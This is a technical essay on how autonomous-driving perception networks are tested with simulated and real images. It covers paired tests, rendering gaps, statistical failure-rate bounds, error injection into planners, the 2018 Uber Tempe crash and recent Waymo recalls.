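The label is the easiest to check. The tester shows the image to someone who hasn't seen the label and asks them to mark every pedestrian. If they don't mark the woman either, because she is in deep shadow or almost completely hidden, the miss shouldn't count against the network.

Labels can also follow a different convention from the one the network has learned. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) describes lidar detectors trained on digital twins (virtual copies) of two roadside sites, where the boxes fit objects more tightly than those in the real data. Suppose a network has learned from annotators who leave a small margin, so it draws a box of 44 by 108 pixels around a pedestrian whose exact rendered box is 40 by 100. The IoU is 4,000 / 4,752, or 0.84, which counts as a match at the COCO thresholds up to 0.80 and an error at 0.85, 0.90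 and 0.95. A network that drew every box this way would get an AP of 70 even if it found every pedestrian. If nearly all the boxes are off in the same direction, that is a sign of this fault.

The tester can check the rendering by keeping the scene fixed and changing only how it is drawn, such as by using different materials, another lighting method or a second engine. If the network misses the pedestrian in only one of four versions, the miss depends on the rendering, though the network may still be partly at fault because its detection is weak. Networks also differ in which rendering changes affect them. In the UrbanCAD tests, plain materials lowered one network's score by nearly five points but didn't lower another's. A miss that persists in every version is more likely to come from the network, but only a real image can confirm this.

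### The paired test

In a paired test, the tester renders a copy of a real scene from the same camera position and runs the network on both images. Each real object then has a rendered counterpart, and the tester records whether the network found both, one or neither, using the same thresholds throughout. Here is an invented result for 1,000 objects:

| | Missed in the rendered image | Found in the rendered image | Total |
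|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in the real image | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Found in the real image | 95 | 845 | 940 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 misses in the rendered images, 45 (32%) also occurred in the real images, and the other 95 occurred only in the rendered ones. Testing on the rendered images predicted 45 of the 60 misses in the real images (75%).

Of the 140 objects the network missed in the rendered images, it also missed 45 in the real images. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, the overlap would be about eight objects, or 6% of the 140. The rendered images are therefore a good guide to where the network fails, but they overstate how often it fails, with a miss rate of 14% compared with 6% in the real images.

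A tester who reviews only the objects missed in the rendered images will overlook the 15 that the network missed only in the real images. Perhaps the real scene had glare that the rendered copy lacked. A simulator can make objects easier to detect than they are in real images, as well as harder.

Even a perfect renderer would not give perfect agreement, because a borderline detection can change between two photographs of the same street. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022), which used a cone detector, therefore also compares real images with other real images to measure how much variation to expect. Suppose a network misses 60 objects in each of two photographs taken a tenth of a second apart, and 50 of the missed objects are the same. If 45 were the same between a real and a rendered image, that would be close to the best result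 possible.

### Equal scores, different failures

Comparing AP on the two sets of images is simpler than pairing objects, but it doesn't show whether the network misses the same objects in both. Suppose a network misses 20 of 100 pedestrians in the real images and 20 of the same 100 in the rendered ones. It segments the rest perfectly and has no false positives. Precision is 1 at the 81 recall levels from 0 to 0.80, so AP is about 80 for both sets. If only four pedestrians are missed in both, which is the number expected by chance, the misses in the rendered images don't help predict which real pedestrians the network misses.

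Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, proposed a measure that avoids this problem. For each of n paired objects, they take the IoU of the best-fitting prediction in the real and in the rendered image, and average the absolute difference:

IPD = (1/n) Σᵢ |IoU_real(i) − IoU_rendered(i)|

In the example with 100 pedestrians, 16 are missed only in the real images and 16 only in the rendered ones. If a missed pedestrian has an IoU of 0, each of these 32 contributes a difference of 1, so the IPD is 0.32 even though the AP scores are identical.

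The measure also works with masks, so the IPD would rise if the network merged two pedestrians in only one of the versions. It doesn't cover false positives, because it starts from the true objects, and the absolute value doesn't show which version was harder.

Chen and Negrut tested the IPD on rocks in photographs of imitation lunar terrain. They rendered the same terrain with two models of how surfaces reflect light, a general-purpose one and Hapke's model from planetary science. For a YOLOv5 detector trained on the real photographs, the IPD was 0.23 with the general-purpose model and 0.32 with Hapke's, so the detector's performance on the general-purpose renderings was closer to its performance on real photographs. An average difference of 0.23 is still large, and they don't compare real photographs with each other, which would show how much difference to expect without rendering.

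Their data also contained label faults. Some rocks were hidden in a wall's shadow in the photographs but visible in the simulation. The two lists of objects therefore didn't match, and the software had to pair the rocks by the pattern of their positions.

### Rendered copies of real drives

The most thorough paired comparison for driving comes from Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*. They used 111 nuScenes scenes, all in daylight and without heavy rain, because no neural renderer for driving could handle lens flare and spray. They fitted a NeRF to each scene while holding back some of the frames, then rendered those frames and ran three 3D detectors on the real and the rendered versions:

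| Detector | mAP, real | mAP, rendered | Loss | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 76.6 |

Detection agreement measures how closely a detector's output on the rendered images matches its output on the real ones. Lindström and colleagues scored the detections on the rendered images as if those on the real images were ground truth, then did the reverse and averaged the two scores. A detector that made the same mistakes on both sets would score 100.

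PETR and BEVFormer did almost equally well on the real images, but PETR's performance dropped twice as much as BEVFormer's on the rendered ones. The size of the simulation gap therefore depends on the network as well as the renderer. This may explain why UniAD and VAD had similar detection scores on rendered replays and real images in the NeuroNCAP tests. A developer can't assume that a renderer validated with one network will suit another.

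The losses were larger in mAP than in the combined nuScenes score, which also includes box errors. Lindström and colleagues infer that the renderings mainly caused missed and false detections, and had less effect on the boxes around correctly detected objects.

Training on some rendered images can adapt a network to the renderer. It raised FCOS3D's score on rendered images from 13.5 to 23.5 but lowered its score on real ones from 32.2 to 31.2. PETR improved from 20.2 to 29.3 on rendered images but lost 3.5 points on real ones. Adaptation can make simulated tests more faithful, but only if the car also uses the adapted network, since that is the network being tested.

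A simulator is most useful for views that the recording car never had, but a paired test isn't possible for those views because there is no real image to compare with. Lindström and colleagues moved the simulated camera sideways and compared BEVFormer's detections with those on the original images, correcting for the shift. Agreement was 77.4 at the original position, 68.3 after 1 metre and 59.5 after 2 metres. Part of that drop would occur even with perfect rendering, because a parked van may hide a cyclist who was visible from the original position.

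An experiment with rotated cameras helps to separate network failures from rendering faults. When the cameras were turned 90 degrees from their normal direction, a network that maps lane lines and road edges scored 5.2, although it had been trained on rendered images. After training with rotated views as well, it scored 17.3. Because the network had already seen rendered images, most of that gain probably came from learning the unfamiliar angle, so at least part of the low score reflected a weakness of the network rather than poor rendering.

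Where no real image exists, a measure of image quality may give some warning. LPIPS and FID followed detection agreement most closely. LPIPS compares how an image-recognition network responds to two matching pictures. FID compares the statistics of two collections of images, so it needs no matching pairs. It can indicate that images from 2 metres to the side are poor, but not which pedestrian in them is badly drawn.

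### Virtual copies of real districts

A copy can also come from a conventional simulator. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, worked with digital twins of two urban districts in South Korea. They located recorded drives on the twin's map, replaced every real car, bus and lorry with the most similar model in the library, and rendered the scene from the estimated sensor positions. A diffusion model then turned the renderings into more realistic pictures. Three detectors trained on real images from the same districts gave these mAP scores:

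| Detector | Real images | Raw renderings | After the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The detectors' scores on the raw renderings were 48% to 58% of their scores on the real recordings, rising to 59% to 69% on the more realistic versions. However, Lim and colleagues scored both sets of renderings against the labels of the real recordings, which the renderings didn't match exactly. The corners of the simulated vehicles' 3D boxes were on average 0.57 metres from their real positions, and the boxes projected into the image had an IoU of 0.60 with the real ones. A detector could therefore locate a simulated car perfectly and still score lower because the car was slightly out of position.

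Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their scores mix misplaced objects with unrealistic appearance. The last two columns partly separate these effects because the diffusion model works from the same layout, so its gain of 4.4 to 7.2 points comes mainly from appearance. A tester could measure the effect of misplacement by scoring the same predictions again, against the simulator's own boxes.

The diffusion model may introduce new label faults, especially for masks. If it redraws a car's outline, the simulator's mask no longer fits the car. Lim and colleagues note that a translation method that keeps more of the simulator's look may suit segmentation better because it preserves the structure.

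Their training results show that the gap between real and rendered images depends on which are used for training and which for testing. FCOS3D scored 6.9 on real images when trained only on raw renderings, and 33.9 when trained on the translated versions. The raw renderings were nearly useless for training, even though detectors trained on real images kept about half their score on them. Many publications report only how well a network trained on synthetic images works on real ones, which is a poor substitute for testing the same network while changing only the images.

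Some comparisons also examine the driving decision. *DecoupleGS* (2026) ran the driving model UniAD on real images and on several simulators' renderings of the same driving. The average error of UniAD's planned path was 0.76 metres on the real images, 0.82 on DecoupleGS's own renderings and 0.94 to 1.15 on those of three other simulators. Two simulators with the same average error could still lead UniAD to plan badly in different scenes. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) compared individual events. A real car drove towards a real obstacle and then towards a virtual copy in the same position, and it stopped in time for both, on slightly different trajectories. The car responded to each obstacle, but it could have stopped in time even if a network had detected one of them half a second later than the other.

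### What the camera adds

A renderer usually produces a cleaner picture than a camera. In *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018) added five camera effects to synthetic images, in roughly the order they arise. The lens causes colour fringes and blur, the sensor affects exposure and adds noise, and the camera's software shifts the colours.

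Their model of exposure shows how a camera loses information. It relates a pixel's value I, from 0 to 255, to the incoming light S:

I = 255 / (1 + exp(−A·S))

where A sets the contrast. To overexpose a picture, the program calculates S for each pixel, adds a constant and converts the result back. Suppose a pedestrian's pale coat has a value of 230 and the sunlit wall behind her 245. With A at 1 and an added exposure of 1, the values become 245 and 251. The difference has shrunk from 15 to 6, and sensor noise can now hide the edge of the coat. In a rendering without this effect, the network might find her easily, and she would be one of the misses that the simulator fails to predict.

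Carlson and colleagues tested these camera effects by training Faster R-CNN on synthetic street images and evaluating it on real ones from KITTI, a German driving dataset. Trained on 2,975 images from Virtual KITTI, a synthetic imitation of that dataset, the detector reached an AP of 54.6 for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Adding copies of the images with camera effects raised this to 61.9, more than the 58.3 it reached with all 21,000 images and no effects. The copies doubled the number of training images, and each network trained for ten passes through its data, so part of the gain may come from longer training.

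In the same experiment, Grand Theft Auto images without camera effects gave an AP of only 46.8 for an equal number of images, even though they look more realistic than Virtual KITTI's. Carlson and colleagues attribute this to Virtual KITTI's similarity to KITTI in layout and other features.

In a paired test, the tester can add camera effects to the rendering one at a time. Suppose the network misses the woman in the photograph but finds her in the rendering. If it stops finding her once the exposure matches, overexposure is a likely cause. But camera effects don't account for the whole gap between photographs and renderings. Lindström and colleagues trained FCOS3D with added noise, blur, colour changes and reduced resolution, and it still scored 13.5 on the rendered images, the same as without those changes.

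### Flagging simulated objects that look wrong

Paired scenes are expensive to build, so a developer may want an automatic check on individual objects. *Automated Identification of Training Data Candidates for Perception Systems*, the Hologram patent application by Doonan and colleagues, describes such a check.

The software runs unperturbed simulated footage through the network and compares the output with the simulator's ground truth. For each error, it cuts out the area inside the object's box and looks up what the object is meant to be. It then compares the cut-out with labelled examples of the same kind of object from real sensor footage, or uses a model trained on a library of labelled objects to measure how well the cut-out matches. If the match is poor, the software flags the object as a fault in the simulation, and developers replace or improve it and run the simulation again. The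 remaining errors go on to labelling and retraining.

The application gives no threshold for a poor match and reports no experiment. The check could also discard the most valuable cases. Pedestrians in unusual costumes are rare, so even a well-drawn one is unlike the known examples, and the software might flag it as a rendering fault. If the comparison model was trained on the same photographs as the tested network, it may have the same gaps.

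The software also inspects only the network's errors, which can bias the results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 simulated pedestrians are badly drawn, and the network misses 30 of them but finds the other 70 because their outlines are unusually crisp. The check can remove the 30 failures but leaves the 70 successes that depend on bad drawing, which inflates the network's results. Checking a random sample of the objects the network found would reveal this bias.

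### Why looking real is not enough

Another way to validate a simulator is to ask people whether its images look natural. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LanEvil*, did this for CARLA scenes containing things that can mislead a lane detector, such as shadows, reflections, tyre marks and cracks. A hundred people from a university campus looked at 150 simulated and 150 real images for three seconds each and rated how natural they seemed on a five-point scale. The simulated images averaged 3.89 and the real ones 3.98.

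Such ratings measure whether a picture looks plausible to people, who easily overlook the slight haze or blur that can make a detector miss a pedestrian. A network might also respond to asphalt texture, which a viewer would hardly notice in three seconds. The real and simulated images were not paired, so nobody judged whether a simulated shadow matched a particular real one.

Zhang and colleagues also ran LaneATT, a lane detector, on both kinds of image. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell steeply from the real test sets to LanEvil:

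| Training data | Real test set | LanEvil | LanEvil, after further training on its clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 96.77 | 48.34 | 62.92 |
| CULane | 76.68 | 55.98 | 68.41 |
| LLAMAS | 93.74 | 58.26 | 66.95 |

The rendering explains at most part of the fall, because LanEvil contains difficult scenes by design. Even a smaller LaneATT trained only on LanEvil images scored just 53.80 on the scenes without misleading features. The last column shows that further training on simulated images with none of the designed illusions raised the scores by 9 to 15 points, so something about the simulated images, perhaps the rendering, the roads or the camera position, had been unfamiliar to the networks. People had rated the two kinds of image almost the same.

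The extended version, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), repeats the human ratings and adds ratings by two vision-language models for driving, which answer questions about traffic scenes. The models' ratings averaged 4.23 for simulated images and 4.32 for real ones. This comparison has the same limitation, because a model's overall rating of a picture doesn't show whether it would recognise the same lane lines in both versions. The two types of network also reacted differently to the simulated images, with shadows doing the most harm to the lane detectors and the least to the vision-language models. Agreement between simulated and real images for one type would therefore be weak evidence of agreement for the other.

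### Hypotheses or evidence

Some researchers treat a failure in a rendered image as a hypothesis that counts only after someone has confirmed it on real images. Others accept a simulated result as evidence in its own right once the simulator has passed validation. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic data as a "probe" for finding failure modes through controlled experiments, which is consistent with both views.

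Hypotheses are useful because they are easy to produce and quick to check. In the paired example, 32% of the rendered misses were real. If a tester photographs ten such situations and the results are independent, the chance of confirming at least one failure is 98%. The simulator can therefore be quite inaccurate and still save a great deal of searching. But some hypotheses are too dangerous to confirm, such as those involving a child running out in front of a moving car, and a test with a dummy on a track only imitates the real situation.

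Supporters of validated simulation can answer that a simulator doesn't have to be a perfect copy. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in how well a system performs in them. It argues that the reality gap can't be eliminated and doesn't need to be, as long as the performance gap is small. Zhang and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that their simulated illusions may differ from real ones in texture, scale and lighting, but they defend simulation as affordable, repeatable and low in risk.

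The survey defines the performance gap as a difference between expected scores, so a gap of zero could still hide failures on different objects. A paired test supports a stronger claim, because it allows a correction. In the invented example, the network missed 32.1% of the objects in the real image if it had missed them in the rendering, and 1.7% if it had found them. Suppose it now misses 200 of 1,000 objects in new simulated scenes. The expected number of real misses is

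200 × 0.321 + 800 × 0.017 ≈ 78

or 7.8%, where the raw simulated figure is 20%.

The two sides disagree about whether those percentages still hold in the new scenes. A tester can measure the percentages only where real images exist, but the simulator is most needed for scenes that have none. The published comparisons give reason to doubt that the percentages carry over, since BEVFormer's agreement fell as the camera moved away from the recorded path, and the validation by Lim and colleagues covered vehicles but not pedestrians. Retraining also changes the relationship. FCOS3D's loss on rendered images fell from 58% to 27% after it trained on some of them. A validation therefore applies to one version of a network, one renderer and a limited range of scenes, and the developer has to repeat it when any of these changes.

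Simulated tests may be more trustworthy for ranking dangers than for measuring them. In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues also collected 1,400 real photographs with the same kinds of illusion and compared them with normal frames. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the lane detectors lost:

| Illusion | Simulated, average of five networks | Real, LaneATT |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 7.39 | 13.55 |
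| Reflection | 6.81 | 12.84 |
| Traffic hiding the lines | 2.88 | 8.61 |
| Road damage | 2.49 | 7.48 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the real losses are five to six points larger, so the simulation underestimated the loss from every danger. Four categories would match in order by chance one time in 24. The columns also cover different networks with different training. In the simulated test, reflections were worse than shadows for the LaneATT version, so the ranking of the two greatest dangers may depend on the network.

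## What the tests say about perception reliability

A simulated test gives a failure rate only for the scenes the tester put into it. If a network misses a woman beside a light pole, the tester has proved that the weakness exists, but to estimate how often the network will miss people on the road, the tester also needs to know how often such scenes occur there.

### From found failures to a failure rate

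Let p(x) be the probability of meeting scene x on the road, and q(x) the probability that the test produces it. Let fail(x) be 1 if the network fails in scene x and 0 if it doesn't. A tester who draws n scenes from q can estimate the failure rate on the road as

r = (1/n) Σᵢ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

The ratio p/q is an importance weight. It gives less weight to scenes that are more common in the test than on the road, and more weight to scenes that are rarer in the test.

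Suppose 2% of pedestrians on the road stand beside a pole. A tester who suspects poles puts one beside 500 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test. The network misses 100 of these 500 people and five of the others, a raw miss rate of 10.5%. Each miss beside a pole has a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, and each other miss a weight of 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. The estimate for the road is therefore

r = (100 × 0.04 + 5 × 1.96) / 1,000 = 1.38%

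The five ordinary misses make up 71% of this estimate. If there had by chance been eight instead of five, the estimate would have been 2.0%. A test that concentrates on suspected dangers is good at finding failures, but its estimate of the overall failure rate can depend on a few ordinary scenes.

Weighting also can't make up for scenes the test never produces. If a simulator has no wheelchairs, q is zero for every scene with a wheelchair user, and the estimate leaves those people out. When a search uses the network's earlier errors to choose the next scene, as MetaOD does, q changes with every result, and usually nobody can write it down.

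The hardest term to estimate is p. A developer can count the pedestrians in recorded footage, but p is the frequency of whole scenes, such as a person in a dark coat beside a pole in low sun. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, and even a long recording will contain few examples of most of them. The frequencies also differ between cities and seasons. In a city where 10% of pedestrians stand beside poles, the same network would miss 2.9% of people instead of 1.38%.

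### Tests without a failure

If a network misses a share r of pedestrians, the probability that it misses none in n independent encounters is (1 − r)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−rn). This probability falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n encounters without a miss, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

r < 3 / n

With 3,000 encounters, the bound on the miss rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were that high, a car that passes 1,000 pedestrians a day would miss one a day on average.

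The encounters have to be independent. Three thousand frames of the same woman, or 100 seconds of video, count as one encounter. Likewise, 3,000 rendered scenes that reuse 20 pedestrian models may count for little more than 20 encounters, for which the bound is about 14%.

In his 2018 slides, Koopman recommends testing complete cars for 3 to 10 times the interval between mishaps that developers want to demonstrate. For a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles, the lower figure is 300 million miles without one, which matches the 3/n bound. The upper figure is a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Koopman's slide allows fewer than ten mishaps over that distance, but 95% confidence requires four or fewer.

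A simulator can cover such distances easily, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated roads. Koopman notes that simulation, like a closed test track, tests only what someone has thought of.

### Many rare causes

In Koopman's example of a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, the surprises come from either 100 or 100,000 equally common kinds. If a test should reveal a kind m times on average, the probability of never seeing it is e^(−m). For a test of a billion miles, this gives:

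| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected occurrences of each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Chance of never seeing a given kind | 0.005% | 99% |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Different kinds seen | 100 | about 995 |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | about 22 billion | 1.01 million |

If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise instead of 100, engineers fix about ten times as many problems, but the car is hardly any safer because 99% of the surprises will come from kinds nobody has seen.

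Both cases produce the same number of surprises, but a developer can tell them apart by counting repeats. A standard statistical method, Good–Turing, estimates the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of surprises. If 1,000 surprises come from 100 kinds, hardly any kind will have appeared only once, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the surprises will be the only one of their kind, so the estimate is about 99%. A team could apply this to flagged perception errors if it can decide when two errors have the same cause.

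A fix can help with more than one kind of surprise. For example, training on neon yellow vests may also help with orange ones. If every fix also fixed 49 related kinds, the 100,000 kinds would behave like 2,000 groups. The test would then reveal 39% of the groups, and the interval between surprises would rise to 1.65 million miles, still far below 22 billion.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman was more confident than in 2018 that real roads have a "heavy tail" of rare events, and he doubted that developers would solve the problem in the foreseeable future. One reason is that ordinary things can combine in ways that call for different behaviour. For example, a car at a stop sign on a fixed pole may drive on once a person touching the pole has crossed, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign.

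Koopman also warns that training on a known case may not fix it. He cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that this happened because engineers find it hard to work out which data would correct a bad behavior in a system trained end to end, from sensor data to driving.

Robotaxi companies already use remote assistants as a fallback when the software has low confidence. An assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene. This helps when a car has stopped in front of a confusing roadblock, but does little when the network has missed a pedestrian, because the miss doesn't trigger a request for help.

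### Ten misses in a row

A network that misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames seems safe enough if the misses are independent, because the probability of missing her in ten given consecutive frames (a third of a second of video) is then 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³.

Triggering conditions such as an unusual coat, a wheelchair or low sun can last much longer than one frame. If such a condition makes a network miss the same 4% of pedestrians in every frame, and it misses everyone else in about 1% of frames, its average miss rate is about 5%. The probability that it misses a given pedestrian for ten frames in a row is then 4%, about 400 billion times higher than if it had a 5% chance of missing each pedestrian independently in every frame.

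A test on separate photographs can't distinguish these two networks, but labelled video lets a tester do so by recording the longest run of frames in which each network misses each person. The car's distance from the person when the run ends also matters, because a network that misses a pedestrian who is too small in the image will usually detect her as the car approaches, but perhaps too late for the car to stop.

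Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, base a test on this distance. They work mainly at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For a car travelling at s kilometres an hour, with a reaction time of r seconds and a friction coefficient f between tyres and road, the stopping distance in metres is

sd = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

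At 48 kilometres an hour with a reaction time of one second, a car needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. A network that first detects an object at 40 metres therefore leaves enough room to stop only on the dry road. Vassilev and colleagues tested five detectors on stop signs in CARLA and required their average confidence to reach a threshold before the car came within the stopping distance. Poor light from fog or a low sun harmed detection the most. They checked the findings against real footage, but only qualitatively.

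### Following errors into driving

A missed object matters only if the car drives differently because of it. Testing this in a full simulation is slow, because the computer has to render every sensor reading and run the detector on it. A perception-error model skips both steps by taking the true positions of the objects and producing a list of objects with the kinds of errors a detector would make.

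Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, trained small networks to imitate two lidar detectors in CARLA. From a description of each object, including its position, speed, type, size and how much of it other objects hide, the networks predict the probability that the detector finds the object and a distribution of likely errors in its position. Using a network in place of the detector cut computing time by a factor of 20, and the simulated car behaved much as it did with the real detector.

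The surrogate handles each real object separately, so it can't produce a false positive. It also can't reproduce an error that depends on something missing from its inputs. For example, a surrogate for a camera network would need clothing as an input to imitate a failure to detect high-visibility vests. If it drew its errors independently for each frame, it would almost never produce a long run of missed detections.

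In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) built a model that can also produce false positives and errors that affect several objects together. They trained it on the errors of three camera-based 3D detectors on nuScenes. A set of random numbers determines which errors the model produces in a scene. They adjusted these numbers step by step to steer a planner, the software that chooses the car's path, towards a collision. To keep the errors plausible, they limited how far each number could move from its average.

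The planned paths led to a collision in 3.36% of cases with the most typical imitated errors of the detector BEVFormer, close to the 3.20% with its real output. The rate rose to 4.47% when each number could move by one standard deviation and to 6.20% with three, 85% above the 3.36% rate. For the other two detectors, the largest increases were 65% and 75%. The errors that caused collisions were no larger overall than the detector's usual ones. The average size of a detector's errors is therefore a poor measure of their danger, because a small error in the wrong place can make the planner brake or accelerate suddenly.

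The search targeted the worst plausible errors and didn't calculate how often they would occur, so the 6.20% is not an accident rate. Hanselmann and colleagues also checked each three-second plan against recorded traffic without driving it. A real car would make a new plan a moment later and might correct the mistake.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, let the errors play out while a simulated car drove. It had to cross a junction through a stream of five other cars with the right of way. The researchers altered the list of detected cars before it reached the driving software. They call all such errors hallucinations, including missed cars. They compared 9,661 runs with the error module switched on with 8,695 ordinary runs, about 1% of which ended in a collision:

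| Added error | Odds of a collision relative to ordinary runs |
|---|---|
| Missed car | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Cars at the wrong angle | 2.52 |
| Car that isn't there | 2.23 |
| Delayed information | 1.81 |
| Cars at the wrong distance | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The effect also depended on which car the error involved, a difference that recall does not reflect because it weights all misses equally. When the software missed the first car in the stream or detected a nonexistent car in its place, the odds of a collision were 6.09 times higher than in ordinary runs. For the third car, the odds were only 0.24 times those in ordinary runs.

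The experiment also compared intermittent errors with lasting ones, which is relevant to long series of misses. In some runs, the software chose at random whether to add the error in each cycle of about 15 milliseconds. In others, it chose once, so the error was present for the whole run or not at all. The probabilities were the same, so both methods added about the same amount of error on average. The odds of a collision were 2.34 times the ordinary odds with intermittent errors and 3.86 times with lasting ones.

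The results for the distance between cars are less convincing. Nascimento and colleagues report that lasting errors reduced the average closest distance by 1.73 metres from 8.62 metres. But the error probabilities averaged 18%, so about 82% of those runs contained no added error. Even if the cars had touched in every affected run, the average could have fallen by only about 1.57 metres. Something else probably differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results don't show the same problem, since error probabilities of 1% and 5% made no significant difference to the odds. But they come from a single junction with no pedestrians and a deliberately simple driving program, so the ratios may be quite different elsewhere.

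### Tracking and other sensors

Developers can object to findings from single images on the grounds that a car drives using a sequence of them. A tracker stores a pedestrian's last position and speed, so it can estimate where she is during a short gap in detection. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car covers less than 5 metres during a gap of a third of a second. But the tracker can estimate her position only after the network has detected her at least once. If the developer lets it bridge longer gaps, it will also retain false positives for longer, which can cause needless braking.

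Other sensors are a stronger reply because they fail for different reasons than cameras do. If a camera system misses 5% of pedestrians and a lidar system independently misses 2%, both miss the same person only 0.1% of the time. But if the camera also misses half of the people the lidar misses, perhaps because of heavy rain, that rate rises to 1%, ten times as high.

Developers also have to decide what the software does when the sensors disagree. If the lidar detects something where the camera network finds nothing, braking every time would make the car stop for steam and blowing leaves, but ignoring the lidar would lose the benefit of a sensor that can detect objects the camera network misses.

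### The crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how a car with several sensors and a tracker can still fail. On the evening of 18 March, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

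The car had lidar, radar and cameras, and was travelling at about 44 miles (71 kilometres) an hour. The NTSB reconstructed how the software interpreted her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
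| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually |

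The radar detected the woman when she was more than 100 metres away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her class, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new, stationary object even though she was walking steadily across the road. When her class stayed the same for a moment, the software assumed that she was moving along the lane like traffic.

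Braking in response to the tracking data could have saved her. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was just under 50 metres away. At the strongest braking the software allowed, 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 28 metres to stop, plus a little more while the brakes built up force. By the time the software detected the danger, only a little over 20 metres remained.

Even then, the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. False positives in perception had therefore weakened the response to a real person. After that second, the software still didn't brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if hard braking could prevent the collision. Uber relied on the human operator to intervene, but she was looking down for most of the last six seconds.

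The crash supports using several sensors but also shows their limits. In the forward camera's recording, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the radar detected her. The software couldn't use that extra time because it kept discarding its record of her movement. A better segmentation network might have given her a stable class sooner, but it would not have removed the braking delay.

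Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified her correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own claim about one known case, and it doesn't show how the new version would handle others.

### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

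Recent recalls of Waymo's robotaxis also involve more than missed objects. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing lights and then drove on too early. The cars had evidently responded to the bus, so the fault was probably in deciding when to go.

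According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the perception software worked, but on faster roads a Waymo car might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles and followed an incident with an empty car on 20 April. Waymo added restrictions for bad weather the same day.

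The cause is less clear for cars that drove into closed construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first explanation concerns planning and the second perception, and the filing's description of the defect doesn't specify how much each contributed. A network could give every traffic cone a perfect mask and the software could still fail to recognise that the row of cones closed the lane.

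According to The Washington Times (2026), one car entered a closed zone near Phoenix on 11 April, and cars did so five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. Because the whole fleet runs similar software, one unusual road layout can cause the same error in many cars. The 13 entries are therefore closer to three independent events for estimating a rate.

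The problem continued after the repair. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) reports that Waymo began updating the software on 16 June to detect and avoid entering construction zones, and returned to freeways on 25 June. In November, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. The state said three had driven into restricted construction zones on separate occasions, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

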